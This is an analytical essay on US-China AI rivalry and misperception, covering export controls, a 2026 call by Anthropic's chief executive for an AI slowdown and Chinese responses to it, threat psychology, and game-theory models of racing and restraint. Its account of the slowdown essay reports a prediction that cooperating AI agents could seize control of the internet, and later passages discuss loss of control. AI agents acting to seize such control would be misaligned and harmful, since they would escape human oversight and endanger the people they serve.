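Even relaxing a restriction could arouse Chinese suspicion. In July 2025 the Trump administration decided to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, openly described the sale as a way to keep China dependent, telling CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The *Financial Times* later reported that some of China's leaders had found his remarks insulting and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

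### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order required the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and national laboratories into one platform that would use AI to help with research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, new materials and chips. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show that the platform could work on one of them.

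This was far from what the commission had wanted. The order does not mention AGI, and much of the research it describes is routine work for the national laboratories. The order also gives a domestic reason for the comparison, which is that those laboratories date from the wartime project. An American scientist might well take the phrase to mean large budgets and tight deadlines.

The executive order launching the Genesis Mission opens by declaring that America is "in a race for global technology dominance". It compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, as a congressional commission had done a year earlier for a race to AGI. Chinese news reports repeated the comparison, describing the mission as an AI Manhattan Project.

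*Global Times*, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, took up the nuclear comparison the following summer. A commentary in *The New York Times* had suggested that Americans treat advanced AI like nuclear weapons, while the Chinese treat it more like nuclear energy. The *Global Times* editorial *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026) broadly accepted the analogy. The editors argued that treating AI as a weapon leads Americans to assume that another country's progress is their loss and that only a monopoly can keep them safe. They blamed this "technological Cold War mentality" for the chip controls and for American suspicion of open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

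They also thought the weapons analogy itself was wrong, because AI models spread far faster than bombs and are cheap to copy and retrain. They pointed out that nuclear energy is also dangerous, and that countries manage it through shared standards and safety rules.

The editors examined their own country much less critically. They described China as a provider of "international public goods" and did not mention military-civil fusion or the Chinese officers who had been writing on AI and warfare for decades. They attributed American secrecy to a wish to dominate, and China's free release of models to generosity and an understanding of how technology progresses. Companies that are behind also have a commercial reason to give models away, since it wins them users.

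### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that leading AI companies "must slow the pace" of improving their systems. He predicted that without a slowdown, AI agents working together might be able to seize control of the internet within a year, and perhaps within six months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Amodei also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to the Associated Press report *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026).

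Amodei's slowdown plan did not offer China equal terms. He wrote that it would be a "grave danger" to Americans and everyone else if China took the lead in AI. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his recommendation that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted Washington to crack down on smuggling, on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

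Amodei saw the two halves of the essay as connected, because a country with a long lead has room to slow down. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what would happen if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. Chinese readers took the same arrangement to mean that everyone would slow down while the United States stayed ahead.

The Foreign Ministry answered fairly mildly. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI and that all parties should work together. The most widely repeated phrase, "Cold War playbook", came from a *Global Times* editorial. The editorial called Amodei's essay an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

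Western reporters sometimes failed to distinguish between these voices. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) attributed "Cold War playbook" simply to Beijing. Stan wrote that China's commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of hegemony. But according to the *Global Times* article that Stan cites, the ministry was responding to a different charge, about distillation, days before the essay came out. *Global Times* belongs to the party, so its editorials matter more than an ordinary newspaper's, but they are often harsher than diplomats are willing to be.

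### What Chinese commentators thought it was for

Many of the commentators thought Amodei was mainly protecting his business. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao pointed to Chinese open-source models that were competing with Anthropic's closed ones on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics specialist in Shenzhen who had once worked with Amodei, argued that AI companies gain from making their technology sound dangerous. If AI will decide the future of civilization, he reasoned, the companies that make it become "strategic infrastructure", which raises their value and their influence on policy.

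*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought a slowdown would let Anthropic pass off weaker growth as "responsible leadership". Liu Dian, of Fudan University, expected stricter testing and outside audits to hurt small companies most, because leading companies could easily absorb the cost.

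The reporters also listed Anthropic's large contracts for computing power, including one with Amazon for more than $100 billion over ten years, and noted that OpenAI had released a new model that same month. They argued that a company that really wanted to slow down would already be doing it.

That does not follow, because Amodei was proposing that companies slow down together, and a company that expects its rivals to keep going may still buy computing power while it waits for an agreement. The timing of the share sale is suggestive, but it would look the same whether or not Amodei meant what he wrote.

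David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, shared the suspicion. He called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules to suit itself, and *Global Times* quoted him approvingly.

Other commentators saw the proposal as another way of pursuing the American government's strategy, so they had to explain why the government opposed it. Trump had dismissed the calls to slow down and declared that "whoever wins AI wins", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. The experts interviewed in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) concluded that both camps wanted the same thing. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," said Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst. In Ma's view, officials were defending American hegemony directly, while the companies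 hoped to hold back their competitors.

Some Chinese experts interpreted both American calls to speed up AI development and American calls to slow it down as attempts to contain China. It is hard to think of an American AI policy that would count against this theory. The experts were right that both camps said they wanted to stay ahead of China, but they gave no weight to the possibility that some Americans also feared the technology.

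Zhou Mi, of a research academy under China's commerce ministry, came close to accusing Americans of mirror-imaging by telling Qi that they always expect the rest of the world to "do to them what they would do to others".

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) suggests that Chinese observers may be making a similar mistake about Amodei. Irene Zhang, who writes for the newsletter *ChinaTalk*, described a conversation in Seoul that summer with a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years. Zhang told him that Amodei believes in liberal democracy, expects AI to make countries vastly more powerful, and therefore wants democracies to have it first. The man was baffled and asked, "It's this straightforward? Then … nothing else?" Zhang wrote that political analysts in Beijing look for American executives' motives in balance sheets and opinion polls, and tend to miss how sincerely some executives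 hold their beliefs.

Zhang also translated a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which had gone viral in China that week. Liu worried that a few companies would keep the best AI for a tiny minority. Letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI, he wrote, would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. The US government started the original Manhattan Project partly because it believed that Germany was working on a bomb. Liu's argument for stopping an American company drew on the same history that the American commission had used to cast the United States as the country that must develop advanced AI first.

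Comments on the post were overwhelmingly supportive, though people who comment on a DeepSeek researcher's blog don't represent China as a whole. *Global Times* had also chosen its own experts. These sources show what some prominent and well-informed people thought, and that the party's press readily spread their views. They don't show how many officials privately took the danger seriously. People could also reject the proposal without dismissing the danger. According to Kanchwala, in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Chinese AI experts who rejected the American calls wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation.

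Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised a more practical problem that would remain even if everyone in Beijing believed Amodei. If the United States wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to the best computing power, she asked the Associated Press, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

### Less hostile readings

Not all Chinese analysts and officials treat American policy as a plot, and Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, spoke as though it could change. In an interview after Xi's visit to Washington in late September, Xie said the relationship should be "a race of catching up with one another", in which neither side has to lose. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports that Xie called AI a possible "new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation" and proposed that the two countries install "guardrails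 and brakes" together. As an ambassador speaking just after a summit, Xie had good reason to sound friendly, and he still warned Washington against drawing an iron curtain around AI.

The state-run *Beijing Review* went further that month and published a column that blamed neither government. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná described how American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs more restrictions. "Neither side needs to seek uncontrolled escalation for the interaction itself to produce it," he wrote. Paraná is an outside contributor and does not speak for Beijing, but the magazine's editors were willing to print an explanation that does not depend on American malice.

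Xiao had made a similar argument in March, citing John Herz on the security dilemma. The two countries could not expect to trust each other, Xiao wrote, but they could exchange information about AI accidents, agree on basic safety principles for high-risk uses and keep an emergency line open. Xiao also thought the two sides understand trust differently. Western governments expect to build it gradually through rules and transparency, while Chinese officials more often want some trust before they cooperate, so an American offer that starts with rules can look risky to them.

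Six months later, Amodei called for cooperation with China on the pace of AI. Xiao told *Global Times* that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage.

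## Why the same conduct looks defensive at home and aggressive abroad

Both countries want AI to help their commanders make decisions. China's State Council asked for this in its 2017 plan. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) describes a similar Pentagon strategy to connect the sensors of all the armed services so that AI could pick out targets and recommend weapons. An American officer is likely to see the Pentagon's strategy as prudent and China's plan as preparation for war, and a Chinese officer is likely to see the reverse. The reasons include ordinary habits of judgement, the nature of the technology, and the money that a foreign threat can bring in.

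### People judge an act by who does it

In the 1960s the American psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked American students to rate actions that he attributed to both the United States and the Soviet Union. The students generally rated the same action more favourably when he attributed it to the United States.

One cause is what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. An American who follows defence policy knows that the Pentagon wants faster decisions because missiles arrive quickly and China's forces are improving. The same person may attribute the Chinese army's interest in faster decisions to aggression, although Chinese commanders have American missiles to worry about.

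Governments make this mistake too. Jervis observed that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, officials usually conclude that they misread its motives rather than the situation it faced. He thought it worth investigating whether they more often misread the situation.

But the actor's identity can also be a good reason for alarm. Taiwan has long dominated advanced chipmaking, and Kot notes that this has troubled Washington much less than China's technological rise. Few people would call that prejudice, since Taiwan is not a military rival. Oskamp's students may also have had good reasons to trust their own government more than the Soviet one.

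Oskamp's results cover only Americans, so they cannot show that Soviet citizens had a matching double standard. They also do not explain why a country becomes a rival. The Communist Party ruled China in the 1980s, as it does now, but the United States helped modernise China's army and sold the country torpedoes and artillery-locating radar because both governments feared the Soviet Union.

### Rivals look more united than they are

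Officials see the quarrels and abandoned proposals inside their own government, but from a foreign government they mostly see finished documents. Jervis argued in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, that people therefore tend to think another state's behaviour is better planned and more centrally directed than it is. They may mistake a junior official's blunder for a deliberate probe, or suspect deception when two ministries contradict each other only because they failed to talk.

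The Manhattan Project recommendation was advice from a commission with no power to carry it out. An analyst in Beijing could more easily mistake it for a decision than one in Washington could, especially after the Department of Energy also compared AI to the Manhattan Project.

American officials disagreed about whether AGI was imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. They also disagreed about chips. President Biden's officials had tried to hold China back by denying it the best ones, whereas David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. The Chinese experts who saw a single strategy of containment behind everything Washington did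 had to overlook much of this disagreement.

Americans can make the same mistake about China by treating company leaders' ambitions as state policy. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said that they want to build AGI. The government's wording is more tentative. In the Five-Year Plan it released in March 2026, it said only that China would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

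But advisory reports sometimes become policy. In 2021 the NSCAI, the commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, asked for tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed them. Transformer, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, traces the key work on those controls to a handful of people, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the NSCAI. A Chinese analyst who read the commission's report as a forecast of American policy would have been right about chips. Foreign readers cannot safely ignore such reports, and they have less information than Americans do for judging which ones will become policy.

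Believing that the other side is unified is harmful when people are already suspicious, because it makes scattered evidence look like a plan. The belief isn't hostile in itself, and it could just as easily lead someone to mistake one conciliatory speech for settled policy.

### Civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart

Even an unbiased observer would struggle to interpret another country's AI programme, because AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. Kot and other scholars use the term "distinguishability" for how easily outsiders can tell which use a country has in mind. When distinguishability is low, a government with aggressive plans can pass off military work as civilian, and a government with peaceful plans has no convincing way to prove its intentions. Nervous neighbours may then treat all of a country's AI work as military.

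Part of the problem is that the same data, algorithms and chips that a large AI model needs can serve a hospital or an army. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for. More capable models are also easier for their users to switch from one task to another. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI systems can't be counted the way planes or missiles can.

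Kot, who wrote the thesis at Oxford, thinks that earlier scholars paid too much attention to the technology and too little to the country that has it. Two features of a country matter most in this account:

- **State and business.** The more control a government has over private companies, the more easily it can press them to hand over technology for military use. Outsiders look for signs such as state shareholdings, subsidies and Communist Party cells inside firms.
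- **Civilian and military industry.** The more the armed forces buy from ordinary technology companies, the likelier it is that a civilian advance will end up in a weapon.

China's army does buy a great deal from such companies. Kot cites a CSET study of 343 AI-related contracts that the army published in 2020. Of the 273 suppliers the researchers identified, about 61 per cent were private technology companies, and most of those were small firms less than about ten years old. An American exporter could not avoid supplying the army just by refusing to deal with the big state-owned arms makers.

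#### Kot's evidence from export controls

If the theory is right, American controls should tighten when Chinese companies become harder to distinguish from the state and the army. Kot finds roughly this pattern. Under Mao Zedong, the state ran the economy and prioritised defence, and the United States embargoed all trade with China until 1971.

After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the United States banned arms sales to China but kept selling dual-use goods, on easier terms for civilian buyers. China's private sector was growing, so American officials thought they could tell the two kinds of buyer apart. Under a 1996 rule, American firms could sell Chinese civilians, without a licence, computers three and a half times as powerful as those they could sell the Chinese army. In 2020, almost 98 per cent of American exports of controlled dual-use goods to China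 still needed no individual licence.

Xi Jinping then tightened the party's hold on business and promoted military-civil fusion. Kot traces the American response through the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. In April 2025 Russia had 1,083 entries, China 1,065 and the United Arab Emirates, in third place, 185. The number of Chinese entries had grown almost sixfold since May 2019, and about two-thirds of the new ones were listed for supporting the Chinese military. Kot says that listing companies one at a time could not keep up because a listed firm can reappear under another name. In October 2022 American officials largely stopped distinguishing between Chinese buyers of advanced chips and applied the controls to the whole country.

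DeepSeek, a private company, illustrates the problem. It publishes its models for anyone to adapt, including the Chinese army. Kot found little public evidence tying it to the military, but by early 2025 American regulators were taking an interest in its researchers' alleged links to military institutions. It's hard to see what DeepSeek could publish to settle the matter.

#### Where the argument is weak

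Kot admits that hostility might explain the whole pattern. Americans who already fear China may both restrict trade and suspect every Chinese company of military ties, in which case distinguishability would have no effect of its own. A proper test would compare two periods in which Americans were equally hostile but Chinese companies' military ties were easier to judge in one than in the other, and Kot doubts that two such periods exist.

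The Entity List is also an imperfect measure of fear about military use. The surge began with Huawei's listing in May 2019, officially for violating American sanctions on Iran. According to Kot, the Trump administration also wanted leverage in trade talks.

The study covers only the American side of one relationship. Kot leaves open whether Beijing worries in the same way about American companies, but there are reasons to think it might. By some accounts, the United States mixes public and private institutions in defence research more thoroughly than China does, and the Chinese planners behind military-civil fusion studied the American system closely. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) notes that Google has quietly dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. In a paper on defence technology for Chatham House, a London think tank, Bego (2026) lists "patriotic tech" and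 the blurring of civil and military boundaries among the trends behind a more security-driven AI race. Chinese officials therefore have much the same question about a new Google model as Americans have about one from DeepSeek.

Distinguishability explains less where military use is a minor concern. Western governments have also clashed with China over electric cars, where the main military worry is the data that the cars' sensors collect.

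### Stronger countries can feel more threatened

*The Damocles Delusion* (Pomeroy, 2025) argues that power makes people more fearful of rivals, which suggests that the country ahead in AI may be the more alarmed of the two. People who feel powerful do not depend much on others, so they pay them less attention and rely more on gut feeling, stereotypes and what they already believe. In international politics, where people tend to think the worst of rivals, those shortcuts make threats look bigger.

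To test this, Pomeroy surveyed 880 adults in Beijing in July 2021. They imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. All read that the neighbour had a 10 per cent chance of eventually using nuclear weapons against them. Pomeroy told one randomly chosen group that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour, and that an attack on the neighbour's nuclear sites would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping the programme. The rest read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack would have a 10 per cent chance of stopping it.

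The respondents then rated the threat from 0 to 10. Those leading the stronger country rated it higher, although the risk of attack was the same for everyone. Before the exercise, Pomeroy had also asked whether they agreed that other countries often have aggressive intentions towards China. That belief affected ratings more among those leading the stronger country, as we would expect if power makes people rely on what they already think.

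An American version of the experiment had the same main result and gave more direct evidence of how power had this effect. Power made respondents more averse to losses and made the situation seem more urgent, and these changes accounted for their greater sense of threat.

Because survey respondents don't usually make foreign policy, Pomeroy also analysed the Cold War documents in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the government's published record of its diplomacy. Where the documents showed a stronger sense of American power, they also tended to show more fear of the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam. In a 2020 survey of Russian elites, those who thought Russia's power was rising were also more likely to see the United States, Ukraine and NATO as threats.

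The evidence is varied, but each part has problems. In the experiment, the stronger country also had a much better chance of a successful attack, so some respondents may have rated the threat higher to justify an attack that would probably work. The documents show only that two attitudes went together, and the alarm may have come first. An official already alarmed by the Viet Cong might play up American power to argue for using it. Earlier experiments by other researchers also did not match Pomeroy's results. In one, people on the stronger side perceived less threat, and others had mixed or null results.

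Pomeroy's theory fits the way some Americans have reacted to much smaller Chinese competitors. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, has raised about $2 billion in all, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The theory also holds that weaker parties watch stronger ones closely, which fits the Chinese military writers who studied every Pentagon project.

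The timing fits Pomeroy's explanation less well. In another of his experiments, people whose country was gaining power felt more threatened than people whose country was losing it. But American alarm about Chinese AI has tended to rise when the American lead seemed to shrink, as it did when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A sense of power also doesn't explain why the same Chinese writers were so anxious, since they thought their country was behind. If Pomeroy is right, though, better Chinese AI may not make Beijing feel any safer.

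### A foreign threat is useful at home

Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told *Transformer* it was "an open secret" in the capital that people can get anything done by linking it to China. *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines how American technology companies have taken advantage of this and treats them as "power brokers" in the race with China. One of the co-authors presented much of the evidence in the *Transformer* article.

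Some of the companies wanted public money. In 2017, seven years before the Manhattan Project recommendation, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete, according to *The New Yorker*. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the armed forces, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir later won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Investors could also profit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar effort to beat China, then started a fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. It was reportedly managing over $1.5 billion when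 the *Transformer* article appeared.

Others wanted lighter regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Mark Zuckerberg had prepared a similar argument for his 2018 Senate testimony on Facebook's handling of personal data. According to his notes, which Abiri quotes, he planned to answer any proposal to break up the company by saying that this would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025 Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced AI models, so that the country could protect its security and keep innovating.

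A hard line on China can go with a successful career, too. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, has advised Palantir's chief executive and is now an under secretary of state. That does not show he said it to advance his career, because people who sincerely fear China are likely to seek such jobs, and an administration that shares their view is likely to appoint them.

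Companies have also used the threat of losing to China to support opposite policies. Anthropic argues that beating China requires tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The two may sincerely disagree about strategy, but Nvidia's policy would also increase its sales, and Anthropic's would hold back some of its competitors.

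Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research organisations that the article names as influences on Biden's China policy. The article discloses this, and it acknowledges that some people who warn about China are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

#### The Chinese side

The same behaviour is much harder to document in China, where companies do most of their lobbying out of public view. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, sees a "comparable, though not identical" pattern in Beijing, in which leaders describe AI as a contest between great powers and then ease rules that might slow it down.

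The main example is China's rules for generative AI. When regulators issued the final version in July 2023, they dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and its unrealistic demand that everything the systems produced be true. They kept the security assessments and the requirement that AI systems uphold "core socialist values". Beijing seems to have been willing to give up some safeguards for speed, but not its control over what people can say.

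Abiri admits that the evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders have to infer the regulators' motives from public statements and successive drafts. The regulators may have eased the rules only to help the economy, and might have done so even without an American rival.

The American threat may also help Chinese companies get money. According to Kot, a state investment fund has backed SMIC and Yangtze Memory, two of China's leading chipmakers. American export controls make it easier to argue for such spending, because they show that China cannot count on foreign suppliers. This does not prove that Chinese executives or officials exaggerate the danger for gain, and the controls they complain about are real.

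Self-interest explains why people repeat warnings about China, but audiences believe them because they already have reasons, good or bad, to fear China. Few Californians would have worried about a website warning that SB 1047 would help Canada.

Claims made for a domestic audience also reach the other country. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

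## How two sides that prefer restraint can still race

In both Washington and Beijing, people who want their government to hold back on AI have to answer the objection that the other country will not. Even if this objection is wrong about what the other government wants, believing it can lead both governments to race. The psychologist Scott Plous described a nuclear version of this problem, between the United States and the Soviet Union, in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985). He called it a perceptual dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but each believes that the other prefers to get ahead.

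### The prisoner's dilemma and the perceptual dilemma

Game theorists had usually modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays the other than if both do.

In an AI version, each government chooses whether to hold back or race. The numbers below rank the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking listed before the Chinese one.

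| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust would not help, because an American government that was certain of Chinese restraint would still race.

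In a perceptual dilemma, each government likes mutual restraint best but thinks its rival would most like to race alone. American officials would see this:

| Perceptual dilemma, in American eyes | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

On this view China will race whatever the United States does, so the United States had better race too, and settle for 2 instead of 1. Chinese officials see the same table with the countries swapped. Both tables are wrong, because each side has misjudged the other. The real preferences are these:

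| Perceptual dilemma, actual preferences | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this last table a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that AI competition between countries looks more like a stag hunt than a race, and warns that either side could set off an escalation by overestimating the threat from the other.

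In a stag hunt, a government's promise to hold back is believable because the government does best by keeping it. Governments in a perceptual dilemma have the same preferences, but each thinks the other would gain by breaking its promise, so neither trusts the other's promise.

### Plous's evidence

To show that the superpowers were in a perceptual dilemma, Plous had to establish what each side wanted and what each thought the other wanted. Plous surveyed the US Senate and what Plous called "surrogate" Soviet political elites, people who stood in for Soviet leaders. Plous also reviewed both countries' public declarations, and concluded that a perceptual dilemma might describe the arms race better than a prisoner's dilemma.

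The Soviet half of the evidence is much weaker. Stand-ins can report how they think Soviet leaders saw things, but they may be wrong, and the Soviet government had strong reasons to say publicly that it wanted disarmament. Senators are better evidence of American views, though they too may want to appear to favour peace, and they did not run American arms policy.

Governments have negotiated over disarmament without wanting it, so taking part in talks does not prove that a side prefers restraint. By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Evangelista's *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* uses declassified American documents to argue that the US government did not favour an agreement at the time. Game theorists call this deadlock, in which a side prefers to keep arming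 even if its rival would stop.

In a survey of Australians from the federal parliament, the Chamber of Commerce, the army and peace groups, respondents more often described the superpowers as being in a prisoner's dilemma than in the perceptual dilemma Plous described, although the groups differed. Many saw both superpowers as aggressive. Australians could have misjudged American and Soviet wishes, just as the superpowers may have misjudged each other's, so these answers do not refute Plous, but they show that the perceptual dilemma was not obvious to people watching from outside.

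Whether Washington and Beijing now prefer mutual restraint in AI is also open to dispute. If they do, a simple calculation shows how confident each would need to be that the other will hold back before doing so itself.

### How sure a government has to be

Rankings alone aren't enough to work out how much risk a government should take, so here the numbers in the last table represent how much each outcome is worth. They are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values. Mutual restraint is worth 4, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 1.

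Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. On average, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above 1/2. A government will race if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely to race than to hold back, even though it likes mutual restraint best.

If being left behind is much worse, at −5, holding back is worth 9*p* − 5 on average, while racing is still worth 2 + *p*. The threshold rises to 7/8. The government still likes mutual restraint best, but it will hold back only if it is nearly certain that its rival will too.

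Some people seem to rate being left behind this badly. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every task, to give the first country that builds it a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". It also cites a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so a Chinese official who took Amodei at his word would have good reason to rate being left behind well below 1.

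The prediction may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts think spies would soon erase any lead. If either view is right, being left behind would be unpleasant but not ruinous, and the threshold would fall back towards 1/2. But a government that believes in decisive advantage will still act on the higher threshold.

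Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the decision depends almost entirely on a guess about the rival. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival will accept the 10 per cent risk to avoid the 20 per cent one. If it put the chance of China going ahead at 5 per cent, it would stop.

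### When the technology frightens both sides

Fear of losing control of AI can also make restraint easier. Suppose officials come to believe that any race could produce a system nobody can control, which would ruin both countries whoever built it, and that this lowers the value of every outcome in which either country races by 6 points. Mutual restraint is still worth 4, but racing alone is now worth −3, mutual racing −4 and being left behind −11. The threshold drops from 7/8 to 1/2 because racing alone is now 7 points worse than mutual restraint, while being left behind is still 7 points worse than mutual racing.

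*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a similar idea. In its model, two countries each develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives. The first country to get AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance *x*, below one half, of getting AGI first.

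A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), minus the cost *c*. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and *x* is one quarter. Accelerating then brings a gain of 20 before the cost. If *c* is below 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is above 20, neither country gains by abandoning mutual caution, though mutual acceleration can also persist. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

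The level of risk that makes restraint preferable depends on how people weigh disaster against victory. Under the assumptions in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a leader who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone once the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent. For a leader who thinks disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. One reader objected that some leaders might value winning enormously because superintelligence could save them from ageing and death.

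A risk large enough to make a mutual pause attractive may still be too small to make a country pause alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for both cases. Suppose two evenly matched countries compete for a winner-takes-all prize, with a 15 per cent chance that racing ends in catastrophe and little uncertainty about the technology. If its rival pauses, a country does better to pause too once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If its rival races, that threshold rises to about 8.9 times. In the wide range between these thresholds, which the paper calls Trust, both countries would rather pause together, but either will race if it expects the other to.

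These models leave out the misperception at the centre of Plous's theory. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks, while Roussel and colleagues leave differences in belief to future work. The models can show when mutual restraint would be stable between governments that understood each other, but real governments have to work out each other's preferences from what they see.

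### Why watching a rival race teaches little

A frightened government and an ambitious one both race, so seeing a rival race does little to show which kind it is.

Suppose American officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that Beijing prefers mutual restraint. They assume that if it doesn't, it will certainly race. Then they see it race. They should lower their 40 per cent estimate, but by less if they think a Chinese government that preferred restraint would be likely to race anyway out of fear.

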